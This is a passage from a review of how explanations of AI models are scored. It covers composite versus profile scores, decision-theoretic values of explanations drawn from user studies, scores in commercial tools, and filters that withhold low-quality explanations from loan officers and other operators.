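The average also depends on how missing values are filled in. LIME's explanations in this study marked parts as important or unimportant without weighting them, so the researchers could not calculate correctness or contrastivity and entered 0 for both. As a result, LIME averaged only about 0.30 despite a completeness of 0.86 to 0.91. On their correctness scale, a random ranking would score about 0.5, and 0 would mean that LIME had ranked the parts in exactly the wrong order. Entering 0.5 for both would roughly double its average. Hesse and colleagues themselves doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods properly.

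In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) criticize the common practice of averaging a few rescaled scores, because one outlier can dominate the average and the average hides disagreement among the scores. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 scores on images, 3D scans and point clouds. For each score, they take each method's median result for every model and dataset, average these medians and rank the methods by that average. They then report the mean, median and spread of each method's ranks, separately for faithfulness, stability and complexity.

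A mean rank doesn't show how much a method's ranks vary between scores. On images, DeepLIFT and LRP Attention have the same mean rank for faithfulness, about 7.5 out of 17. DeepLIFT's ranks run from 2 to 14, while LRP Attention ranks first on three of the 11 faithfulness scores and last on another. Averaging also weights the kinds of test implicitly, because every score counts equally. Adding a near copy of the deletion score would give that kind of test more influence.

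No method did well on everything in LATEC. Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability, but on images it came last on all three complexity scores. Any overall winner would therefore depend on how much weight complexity gets, and Klein and colleagues think existing scores measure complexity badly for images. They found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and models of the same kind, but *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), which tested eight methods on six models and four datasets, found that rankings often failed to carry over.

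Averaging can also hide a contradiction between settings. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) used average ranks in the style of LATEC to compare eight versions of three methods. Their own method came first with 3.39, ahead of the best version of Kernel SHAP with 3.74. On faithfulness correlation, that version of Kernel SHAP had the best average rank of the eight (2.13) when removed features were replaced in one way, and the worst (6.63) when they were replaced with black. The composite averages these two results, although they may test different claims.

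A composite score can also help build a new explanation. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) scored explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor (which explains a prediction with a simple rule) for complexity, stability and faithfulness. They used TOPSIS or a similar method to combine each explanation's scores into one weight, then merged the three feature rankings using those weights. They aimed for a merged explanation that avoided the worst result on any score.

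On German credit data, the merged explanation's average ranks among the four were 1.6 for complexity, 2.4 for stability and 2.1 for faithfulness, where 1 is best. SHAP's were 3.4, 1.0 and 2.0, so it did better on stability and faithfulness. With equal weights, the merged explanation would be slightly ahead overall (2.03 against 2.13). SHAP would lead if complexity had less than about 29% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally. Chatterjee and colleagues assumed equal weights when they built the merged explanation and say that other weights need study.

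The merging rule mattered even more. Replacing a weighted sum with a form of majority voting moved the merged explanation's complexity rank on the German data from 1.4 to 4.0, the worst possible. With voting, it also ranked worst for complexity on the other four datasets. All of these comparisons used only five cases per dataset.

The Optimum Explainability Score (OPS) shows how units can act as weights. Moustafa, in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, defines it, apart from a constant, as a distance from an ideal of no features and full coverage:

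OPS = √((100 − V)² + C²)

V is the percentage of cases for which the method produces an acceptable explanation, and C is the average number of features per explanation. A lower score is better. A method that covers 90% of cases with 5 features scores √(100 + 25), or 11.2, and beats one that covers 99% with 12 features, which scores 12.0. The formula treats one missing percentage point as equivalent to one extra feature only because coverage is measured in percent. The ideal point is fixed, so adding a third method can't reverse the order of the first two. Another formula combines OPS with a faithfulness score, using weights the user sets. Moustafa has not yet applied OPS to real explanation methods, so there is no ranking to test.

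### Composite or profile?

The best argument for composite scores is that some decisions require ranking the options. A lender has to send an explanation with each refusal, so it must choose a method for producing one. If its staff choose by looking at a table of scores, they weigh the scores without recording how. Publishing a composite's components and weights lets others recalculate the result and object to it. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) argues that users should understand how the components lead to the overall score, and proposes decision rules as a clearer way to combine them.

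Publishing results for different weights can expose a mistaken conclusion. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) used simulated data to compare formats with a score that combined comprehension and well-placed trust. As the weight on trust rose, the preferred format changed from detailed text to spoken analogies. The paper concludes that the trade-off is not sensitive to particular weights, even though the preferred format in its own results depends on them.

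The main alternative to a composite is a profile, which lists the scores side by side. It keeps the information that a composite discards but leaves the weighing to the reader. An evaluator can rule out some explanations without choosing weights, by removing any that another explanation beats on at least one score and matches or beats on the rest. In *FunnyBirds*, this leaves four of the 24 combinations. One of them remains only because its correctness is 0.03 higher than BagNet's, a difference small enough to be noise. The filter becomes less useful as the number of scores grows, because almost any explanation will be best on one of them. It doesn't help in choosing between {x₁} and {x₃}, because each beats the other on one score.

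Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist based on majorities instead. If no candidate beats all the others, the evaluator keeps the smallest group in which every member beats every outsider on most scores. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, this method gave a full ranking of the models for 40, a clear winner for another 21, and a shortlist smaller than the full set for 18 of the remaining 19. The method avoids explicit weights, but it still weights the scores equally by giving each one vote.

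A separate composite score for each purpose is often a better compromise. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) rates five families of explanation methods from 1 to 5, with three sets of weights. Extracted rules come first for ease of auditing and tracing (5.0), counterfactuals for being understandable and actionable (5.0), and SHAP for a mix of faithfulness, debugging and efficiency (4.9). The ratings come mainly from a reading of the literature, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but a single average would have hidden that each purpose has a different winner.

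An evaluator who reports any composite score should also report its components and the range of weights over which the same explanation wins. For the three-feature model, the evaluator would state that {x₃} wins whenever w is above 0.2 on the unscaled scores. A reader who thinks sufficiency matters more than four times as much as comprehensiveness can then choose {x₁} without disputing any of the measurements.

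## Is one number enough once the task is fixed?

Once the task, the users and the payoffs are fixed, one number can rank explanations by how much each improves the users' decisions. But the ranking may reverse on another task, and an explanation can score well just by persuading people to follow an accurate model.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) makes the strongest case for using a single number once the task is fixed. Without a task, somebody has to choose the weights in a composite score, but a task comes with its own standard of success. Guo and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as information for a decision, and measure its value by how much it could improve, or does improve, the quality of that decision.

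### Describing a task as a decision problem

The approach comes from statistical decision theory. In the lender's case, a loan officer's task would have four parts:

- The state is the unknown fact that determines which choice is best, such as whether the applicant would repay.
- The actions are the available choices, here to approve or refuse.
- The payoff is a number for each combination of action and state, such as 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake.
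- The signal is everything the officer sees before deciding, such as the file, the model's prediction and an explanation.

The evaluator also needs to know how often each signal occurs with each state, which usually requires past cases with known outcomes. Such cases can be hard to get. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The payoffs determine when information is worth having. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while doing no biopsy has a fixed payoff of ε. The expected payoff of a biopsy therefore equals the probability of disease, so the doctor should order one when that probability is above ε. If an explanation corrects the doctor's estimate from 20% to 30%, the correction changes the decision when ε is 0.25, but it is worth nothing when ε is 0.1 or 0.5 because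 the decision stays the same.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values. In the formulas below, R is the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees only the information in brackets, knows all the probabilities and always makes the best choice. B is the average payoff of real people who see the input and the model's prediction.

theoretical value = R(input) − R(nothing)

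complementary value = R(input and human decision) − R(human decision)

behavioral value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

Suppose 60% of loan applicants would repay. Someone who knew nothing else would do best by approving everyone and would be right 60% of the time. If an ideal reasoner with the applicants' files would be right 85% of the time, the theoretical value is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25.

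The complementary value accounts for what the loan officers already know. If an ideal reasoner would be right 75% of the time seeing only the officers' decisions and 87% of the time seeing the files as well, the complementary value is 0.12. The behavioral value is measured in an experiment. If officers are right 76% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the behavioral value is 0.03, a quarter of the complementary value.

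*Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends calculating the theoretical and complementary values before running an experiment. If either is small, the task leaves little room for improvement, so a disappointing result would reveal little about the explanation. In the paper's house-price example, knowing a house's age, bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.4 to 26.1). If the reasoner already had a person's estimate of the price, the same information reduced the error by only 9 points (8.1 to 9.9).

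The behavioral value can be negative. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching papers to reviewers in which most people who saw highlighted text thought it was helpful but made worse decisions. The behavioral value can also exceed the theoretical one. If the officers were right 80% of the time with explanations but only 50% without them, which is worse than approving everyone, the behavioral value would be 0.30.

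### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

The explanation appears only in the formula for the behavioral value. This is because most methods calculate an explanation from the input and the model's prediction. An ideal reasoner who has both could do the same calculation, so the explanation would not change their probabilities, choice or expected payoff.

In the mathematician David Blackwell's terms, such an explanation is a garbling of the input, meaning that someone could produce it from the input without knowing anything more about the state. Hullman concludes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the upper limit on performance depends on the task, not the explanation method. Therefore, only the behavioral value, not the theoretical or complementary value, can be used to choose between two such explanations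 of the same prediction.

People can still benefit, because they don't use all the information in front of them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people may misinterpret a signal or give it too much or too little weight. A loan officer with a long file may overlook an odd utilization figure until an attribution points to it. An officer who knows the file well may use the attribution to check whether the model's reasons make sense and decide whether to trust its prediction.

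Someone who knows nothing about lending can't make that check. Guo and colleagues conclude that such a person could benefit only from direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as part of explainable AI.

The argument also doesn't cover explanations that draw on something the decision-maker can't see, such as a model's internal activity. These may help even an ideal reasoner.

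### Results from two user studies

Guo and colleagues applied their definitions to data from earlier experiments. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They were right 51.1% of the time without help and 61.9% of the time when they saw the label predicted by a model that was 87% accurate.

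Other groups saw the label with an explanation. A heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the model, and a random heatmap shaded words chosen at random. The example-based explanation showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one.

| Added to the model's label | Behavioral value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
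| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

The intervals are rough estimates based on the 1,600 judgments that each of Lai and Tan's groups made. These estimates assume the judgments are independent, so the true intervals are probably somewhat wider.

The random heatmap produced most of the gain that the real one did, although it contained no information about the model's reasons. The difference between the two was 0.03, about as large as its margin of error.

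In Lai and Tan's data on trust, people followed the model's label 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. The model was 87% accurate, so if people had followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy with real heatmaps would have been 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or 71.2%. It was actually 72.5%, so most of the gain from real heatmaps probably came from following a good model more often, not from noticing its mistakes. Telling people how accurate the model was, without any explanation, raised their accuracy to 74.6%.

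The behavioral value correctly counts this as an improvement, because people did make better decisions. But the same persuasion would make decisions worse if the model were usually wrong when people disagreed with it.

In the second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative. For the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw its explanation. The spread of individual results implies a 95% interval of about −2.5 to +0.5 percentage points for the difference. Guo and colleagues found behavioral values near or below zero.

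People had less to gain from being persuaded by the AI here, because they were right about beer reviews 82% of the time on their own and the AI was right 84% of the time. The comparison group also had more help than the one in the deception study, because it saw the AI's confidence in each answer, which is direct information about whether to trust it. A behavioral value therefore depends on what people have without the explanation, so we can't use it to rank explanations from two studies with different comparison groups.

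Even when an AI has useful information, people may not use much of it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compared decisions with the best an ideal reasoner could do. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the possible information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people had the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only 30%. A better explanation could help people use more of the AI's information, but these results don't show that any existing explanation would.

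### An audit with sparse-autoencoder explanations

Guo and colleagues also applied their approach to descriptions of internal features. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then randomly assigned one of the two to each test prompt. The auditor had to decide from a single prompt and the generated text whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. In some conditions, the auditor also saw descriptions of one to five sparse autoencoder features.

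The language model Qwen3-14B wrote the feature descriptions and also acted as the auditor, with no human participants. Its gain in accuracy rose from 0.00 to 0.04 as it was shown more features.

This is weak evidence about human auditors. A model may find its own descriptions easier to use than a person would, or make different mistakes. The instructions also differed, because Qwen was told that it was a security analyst only when it was given features. This could account for some of the gain, although it would not explain why the gain grew with the number of features.

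The value also depends on treating each output as a separate decision, whereas a real auditor could examine many outputs from one model. Suppose the auditor would be right about 60% of individual outputs without the features and 64% with them. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 outputs would be right about 98% of the time without the features and 99.8% with them. The gain would fall from 4 points to less than 2, even though the features and the auditor were the same.

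### Four faults and Blackwell's ordering

An example shows why the number depends on the task. A lender's model has a fault. Either the credit-bureau data or the bank-account data has failed, and the fault affects either new or existing customers. The four combinations are equally likely. One explanation reveals which data source failed, and the other reveals which customers are affected.

| Explanation | Accuracy in choosing which source to repair | Accuracy in choosing which customers to contact |
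|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reveals the source | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reveals the customers | 0.5 | 1 |

Each explanation is worth 0.5 on one task and 0 on the other. A score that doesn't depend on the task must rank the source explanation higher, rank the customer explanation higher, or rank the two equally. The first two rankings are each wrong for one task, and the third is wrong for both.

Measuring the amount of information doesn't help, because each explanation narrows four possibilities to two and so provides one bit. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives a more everyday example. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbor who asks why could be told either that it was because of the thatch or that it was because of the drought. In the paper's model, both answers rule out equally many possible causes, but the thatch answer is more useful to a neighbor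 deciding whether to replace a thatched roof, while the drought answer is more useful to someone deciding whether to move away from the drought.

Some explanations can be ranked without choosing a task. For any decision about the fault, an explanation that reveals both the source and the customers is at least as good as one that reveals only the source or only the customers. A reliable report of the source is at least as good as one with random errors. Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning it can be produced from the first by removing information or adding random error. Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of signals unranked, including the source-only and customers-only explanations, because neither can be produced from the other.

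The ordering assumes ideal use, so it does not always apply to people. An operator who receives a complete but very long report may do worse than one who receives only the relevant part.

A measure that seems independent of any task may have one built in. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Counting bits is valid in this sense because it gives the value of news to a forecaster who assigns a probability to each possible fault and earns the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one. An engineer who has one repair to make faces a different decision problem, so the number of bits may not match the value of the news to the engineer.

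If the lender knows how often each task will arise, it can average each explanation's value over the tasks. When 70% of decisions are about repairs and 30% about contacting customers, the source explanation is worth 0.35 and the customer explanation 0.15. Each explanation has a single number again, but the ranking would reverse if the percentages were swapped.

### Unknown payoffs and different users

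People often can't say how much worse one mistake is than another, so Guo and colleagues test a range of payoffs. When there are two states, such as disease and no disease, they need only vary the threshold, the probability at which the best action changes, as ε does in the biopsy example. If one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable whatever the payoffs. Otherwise, the evaluator can report the value at the least favorable threshold.

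The evaluator still has to limit the range of thresholds. A doctor who would order a biopsy no matter how small the chance of disease gains nothing from information about individual patients, so the worst case over all possible thresholds is always zero.

Varying the payoffs also works better for ideal reasoners than for people. An evaluator can calculate what an ideal reasoner would do under new payoffs, but people may respond unexpectedly, so the evaluator has to measure the behavioral value again.

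The experiment's participants need to know the payoffs too. Hullman's *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) argues that many studies are uninformative because they define the decision task too loosely. Suppose researchers pay loan officers for each correct decision but judge them as if a bad loan were five times as costly as a wrong refusal. An officer paid for accuracy should approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but under the researchers' payoffs the threshold should be 83%. An officer could do the assigned task perfectly and still appear to have misused the explanation.

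Users also differ in how much an explanation helps them. In Lai and Tan's study, people who found the heatmaps useful were more accurate than those who did not. In a sample of Bansal and colleagues' participants, 22% said they had mostly ignored the AI, so an explanation could do little for them. What people already know matters too. In the house fire example, someone who already knows that drought was a cause gains more from hearing about the thatch.

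The complementary value partly answers this objection, because it starts from the decisions of a particular group. A lender could calculate it separately for new and experienced officers. But the lender would then have two numbers, and averaging them would hide cases where an explanation helped one group and harmed the other.

### Rare harms hidden by averages

Bansal and colleagues' near-zero averages combine effects in opposite directions. For beer reviews and a set of law-school logic questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, if an AI is right 84% of the time, and its explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right but lower it by 10.5 points when the AI is wrong, the average effect is zero. For book reviews, the explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI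 was wrong. A developer who saw only the averages would miss this difference.

The framework can account for serious harms by giving them larger negative payoffs. Suppose explanations prevent 100 wrong refusals but cause three ruinous loans. Officers make 97 more correct decisions, so accuracy rises. But if a ruinous loan is 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the total payoff falls by the equivalent of 50 wrong refusals.

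This works only if the evaluator has anticipated the harm and the experiment is large enough to detect it. If an explanation causes a disaster in one decision out of 1,000, an experiment with 500 decisions has about a 61% chance of observing none. The experiment's estimate of the behavioral value would then be too high, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the data.

### Purposes other than better decisions

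Someone may deserve an explanation even if it does not improve a decision. In a comment on Hullman's post, one reader objected that judging people with an unexplained algorithm fails to respect them as persons. The reader imagined an AI that correctly advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If she is told that the reason is the department's mistreatment of women, she might enroll in protest. The explanation would then make her decision worse as measured by expected regret, but she may have good reasons to enroll that this measure ignores.

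Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified. But she added that much research on explanations has no clear goal even when the task is suitable for optimization. Guo and colleagues also accept that decision theory may be a poor guide when past data are of little use for predicting the future, as in choosing which unusual start-up to fund. They think testing several versions of the problem can help somewhat, and they leave the rest to future work.

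Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, partly fits the framework. An explanation that reveals a clerical error helps an applicant decide whether to appeal, and the payoff could include the cost of the appeal and the chance of success. But someone who believes applicants have a right to reasons will not accept an explanation's low value as grounds for withholding it.

A radiologist who is liable for mistakes may refuse to use an accurate AI that doesn't explain its answers. Explanations could then be worthwhile because they persuade radiologists to use the AI. An experiment that requires everyone to use it would not measure this benefit.

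### The cost of measuring

Of the three values, only the behavioral one can rank most explanations, and it is the most expensive to measure. Bansal and colleagues recruited more than 1,600 crowdworkers for three tasks and ended up with about 100 for each condition. Given the spread of results on the beer reviews, an experiment would need about 480 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of one percentage point. At that study's average payment of $3.35, two groups would cost about $3,200. Loan officers or doctors would cost far more, and a new explanation method, task or group of users would require another experiment.

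Guo and colleagues reply that calculating the theoretical and complementary values first can prevent wasted experiments. This saves a lot of work if it rules out a task on which no explanation could help much. But a simple estimate of these values goes wrong when every review or scan is different. It would treat each one as a perfect clue to its own outcome, so the ideal reasoner would appear never to make a mistake.

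To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar inputs and check that the estimated performance holds on separate data. Grouping discards details that people can still see, so people could in principle exceed the supposed upper limit. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend showing participants the grouped versions. That would make the comparison fairer, but a doctor reading a composite of several patients' scans is no longer doing the job the number was meant to describe.

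## Does a score help the people who operate an AI system?

A displayed score can help operators catch an AI's mistakes if low scores tend to accompany wrong answers. But few controlled studies have shown people an explanation score, and the clearest positive result comes from a score that does not measure faithfulness. Commercial tools mostly show their scores to developers rather than operators.

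### Scores in commercial tools

Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running models, returns a number called approximationError with each feature attribution. Exact Shapley values take too much computation, so Vertex AI estimates them or close relatives, and the number indicates how rough the estimate is. For the integrated gradients method, Vertex AI adds up the attributions and compares the total with the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for a baseline, such as an applicant with median values in every field. If the error is above 0.05, Google suggests that developers consider changing the settings, for example by using more calculation steps.

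A low error means the total is right, but the individual weights could still be wrong. In the three-feature model, the output is 0.9 for the full input and 0 when every feature is missing. Any three weights that add up to 0.9 would pass this check, even if they gave all the credit to x₃.

Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, offers several scores in an open-source library. Some have misleading names. A high Explainability Ease Score means predictions depend on the features in a complex way, and a high Feature Importance Stability score means the important features vary from one part of the data to another. A manager who assumed a score of 0.9 was good would be wrong about both. Another score, Surrogacy Efficacy, measures how well simple rules can explain the model's predictions.

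Driverless AI, a model-building product from the company H2O, uses a score to configure its explanations. According to its guide *Interpreting a Model*, the software builds simple regression models that imitate the main model, one for all the training data and others for clusters of similar cases. It chooses the number of clusters using R², the share of the variation in the main model's predictions that the simple models reproduce.

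All three companies describe these numbers to people who build or check models. A loan officer would see one only if a developer chose to display it. The documentation is good evidence of what the products calculate, but it doesn't show that the numbers improve anyone's decisions.

A lender could use a score to choose an explanation method before deployment or to withhold explanations that score below a threshold. It could also show loan officers the score beside each explanation.

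### Do explanations improve decisions?

Choosing explanations by their scores can help operators only if better explanations lead to better decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* cites a meta-analysis of "370 studies" as evidence that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. That meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, not 370 studies. Each effect size is a difference in average performance divided by the spread between participants, and one experiment can contribute several.

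| | Effect sizes | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

People did better with AI than without it, but the gain was almost the same whether or not the AI's output came with an explanation. The two rows mix different tasks, systems and participants, so this is weaker evidence than a single large experiment that added explanations at random. The analysis also does not separate good explanations from bad ones.

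A newer analysis is more favorable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People's gains over working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this result exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in other ways.

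Larger gains also don't show that people became better at spotting mistakes, since anyone who follows a good AI more often will improve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations increased it by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

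Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested people on mazes, with an AI that suggested an answer and sometimes highlighted its path. The highlighted path made people less likely to accept wrong answers on hard mazes, probably because following a marked path takes much less effort than solving a hard maze. It made no difference on easy and medium mazes.

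The same explanation can also help one operator and mislead another. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who already knew how to solve a problem did very well with a summary of the AI's reasoning and seldom trusted a wrong answer. For people who did not know the solution, the summary was the most harmful of the explanations tested. A single score for the summary would hide this difference.

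### How correct do explanations need to be?

A developer who chooses an explanation method by its faithfulness score assumes that operators will benefit from higher faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the experiment that set the correctness of explanations at four levels, suggests that whether they benefit depends on where the improvement occurs.

Each explanation highlighted part of a curve, and its correctness was the share of the highlighted region that overlapped the part that determined the AI's decision. People predicted 69.0% of decisions correctly with fully correct explanations, 62.5% at a correctness of 85%, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two levels could have been due to chance, and the bottom two did not differ meaningfully.

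On this task, raising correctness from 55% to 70% would have helped users very little, while raising it from 70% to 100% would have improved their accuracy by about 15 points. The thresholds are probably different for loan files or medical scans, and a developer who doesn't know them can't tell whether a higher score will help operators.

The experiment also gives a reason to want a score. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so their ratings were a poor guide to how well they were doing when the explanations were flawed.

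Bad explanations can do harm that lasts beyond the decision. The same paper describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate both while they worked with the AI and when they later did the task alone. In a bird classification experiment by Morrison and colleagues, incorrect explanations harmed non-experts the most. Both experiments compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones, so they can't show how much a small difference in a faithfulness score matters.

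### Showing the score to users

In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of showing people a score. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly answered a question about a photograph they could not see. A blind person using such a system is in a similar position. Participants saw the question, the answer and the AI's explanation, and some also saw a score.

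The researchers combined two scores. To calculate visual fidelity, they use GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images. It turns the details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions, then answers them from the photograph:

visual fidelity = details confirmed ÷ details checked

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the AI's answer more than the alternatives. The researchers hide any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, then use another model to estimate how strongly the remaining text supports each one:

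contrastiveness = support for the AI's answer ÷ total support for all possible answers

In one example, the AI wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon, citing a clock and the shadows. Only half of the details were confirmed, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The text supported noon at 0.98 but also supported afternoon at 0.72, so contrastiveness was 0.57. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 0.29, which is a useful warning about an explanation that sounds convincing.

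On one set of questions, showing participants this combined score with the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 points compared with showing the explanation alone. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected correct answers 5.3 points less often. Each group made only 300 judgments, so the margin of error for the gain in accuracy is roughly 8 points. The real scores also worked better than random numbers, so the gain can't be explained only by people being more careful when they see a number.

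People did about equally well whether the researchers labeled the same numbers as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or the AI's confidence. Calibration mattered more than the label. A score is well calibrated if, for example, the AI is right in about 80% of the cases that score 0.8. Among the four kinds of score the researchers compared, better calibrated ones tended to lead to better decisions, though four is too few to establish how strong the relation is.

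These results suggest that the score helped mainly by indicating how likely the answer was to be right. The experiment does not show that displaying a faithfulness score would help. Visual fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the photograph, not the model's reasons, so an explanation invented after the fact could score perfectly if it described the photograph accurately.

The benefit may also not carry over to another system. In a separate test on questions from blind and low-vision people, the combined score was slightly higher on average for GPT-4o's wrong answers than for its right ones. He et al. attribute this mainly to the dataset, which marked some valid answers as wrong. A lender would still need to check a score against its own past cases before showing it to officers.

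### Withholding low-quality explanations

If operators can't judge explanations well, a system could remove the bad ones before anyone sees them. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter, called REX. When an explanation scores below a threshold, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction and leaves the decision to a person. This is safer than hiding only the explanation, which would leave the operator with an unexplained prediction that might be wrong.

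REX learns from labeled examples to predict whether an explanation is high or low quality, using the explanation's feature weights and its faithfulness and stability scores. A higher threshold removes more bad explanations but gives people more decisions to make on their own.

The researchers collected human labels for explanations of a model that estimates the chance that a soccer shot will produce a goal. They recruited 175 people who knew the sport and kept the ratings of 149 after quality checks. Each of 1,050 explanations received five ratings. Raters saw the players' positions, the prediction and the weight of each feature, then rated their agreement with the explanation from 1 to 5. The researchers labeled an explanation low quality if its average rating was below 3, and removed explanations on which the raters disagreed too much.

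They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a filter ranks a random high-quality explanation above a random low-quality one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Basis for withholding | AUROC on human ratings |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| Existing score trained to imitate human ratings | 0.53 |
| How unusual the explanation is | 0.49 |
| The model's confidence in its prediction | 0.46 |
| How unusual the input is | 0.39 |

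REX was clearly better than the alternatives, but it would still rank about one in three pairs incorrectly. The result for confidence means that withholding only uncertain predictions will not reliably remove explanations that people consider poor.

Stradiotti and colleagues compared REX with filters that use only faithfulness or only stability on five datasets with simulated labels. On a sleep dataset, REX scored 0.77, faithfulness alone 0.67 and stability alone 0.57. However, an explanation counted as high quality only if it passed separate tests of faithfulness, stability and plausibility. The researchers had therefore built the labels partly from REX's own inputs, which gave it an advantage over any filter that uses a single score. A version of REX trained only on the simulated plausibility judgments scored 0.76 on the same dataset.

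The human ratings raise a different concern, because they measure whether raters agree with an explanation, not whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose a lending model relies on an applicant's postcode, and its explanation correctly reveals this. Raters who think postcodes should not matter would rate the explanation poorly, and a filter trained on their ratings would withhold it. The loan officer would then decide the case without the model, which may be good for that applicant. But nobody would learn that the model relies on postcodes unless the lender kept the withheld explanations and had a developer examine them.

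The researchers did not test whether REX improves operators' decisions. Such a test would need to count the extra work as well as the mistakes avoided.

### When an average of 0.9 hides the errors

Suppose a lender's model handles 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. Its explanation scores average 0.93 on the 950 correct decisions and 0.33 on the 50 mistakes. The overall average is (950 × 0.93 + 50 × 0.33) ÷ 1,000, or 0.9.

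A second explanation method scores 0.89 on the correct decisions and 0.80 on the mistakes, for an average of about 0.89. A developer who chose by the average would pick the first method. But if officers catch 20% of mistakes when the explanation is poor and 60% when it is good, they would catch 10 of the 50 with the first method and 30 with the second. Scores on the mistakes have little effect on the average because mistakes make up only 5% of the cases.

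Showing officers the average score would not help either, because it is the same for every file. Scores for individual files could help. Suppose the lender uses the first method and withholds every prediction whose explanation scores below 0.5. Officers then decide 100 files themselves, 40 that the model got wrong and 60 that it got right. The model's error rate on those files is 40%, compared with 5% overall. The other 10 mistakes still reach officers with high scores, which could make them harder to catch.

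All of this depends on explanations scoring lower when the model is wrong. A faithfulness score may not be lower in those cases, because an explanation can accurately describe a mistaken decision. If the score were unrelated to the model's mistakes, withholding 100 files would remove only about five of the 50. The lender can check by comparing the scores for past decisions it knows were right with the scores for those it knows were wrong.

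It could also tell officers where the model tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The 225 participants judged reviews, satellite images and birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people identify the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. A loan officer who knows that the model often misjudges applicants with short credit histories can check those files more carefully, even when the explanation has a high score.

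## Can an auditor or regulator rely on a score?

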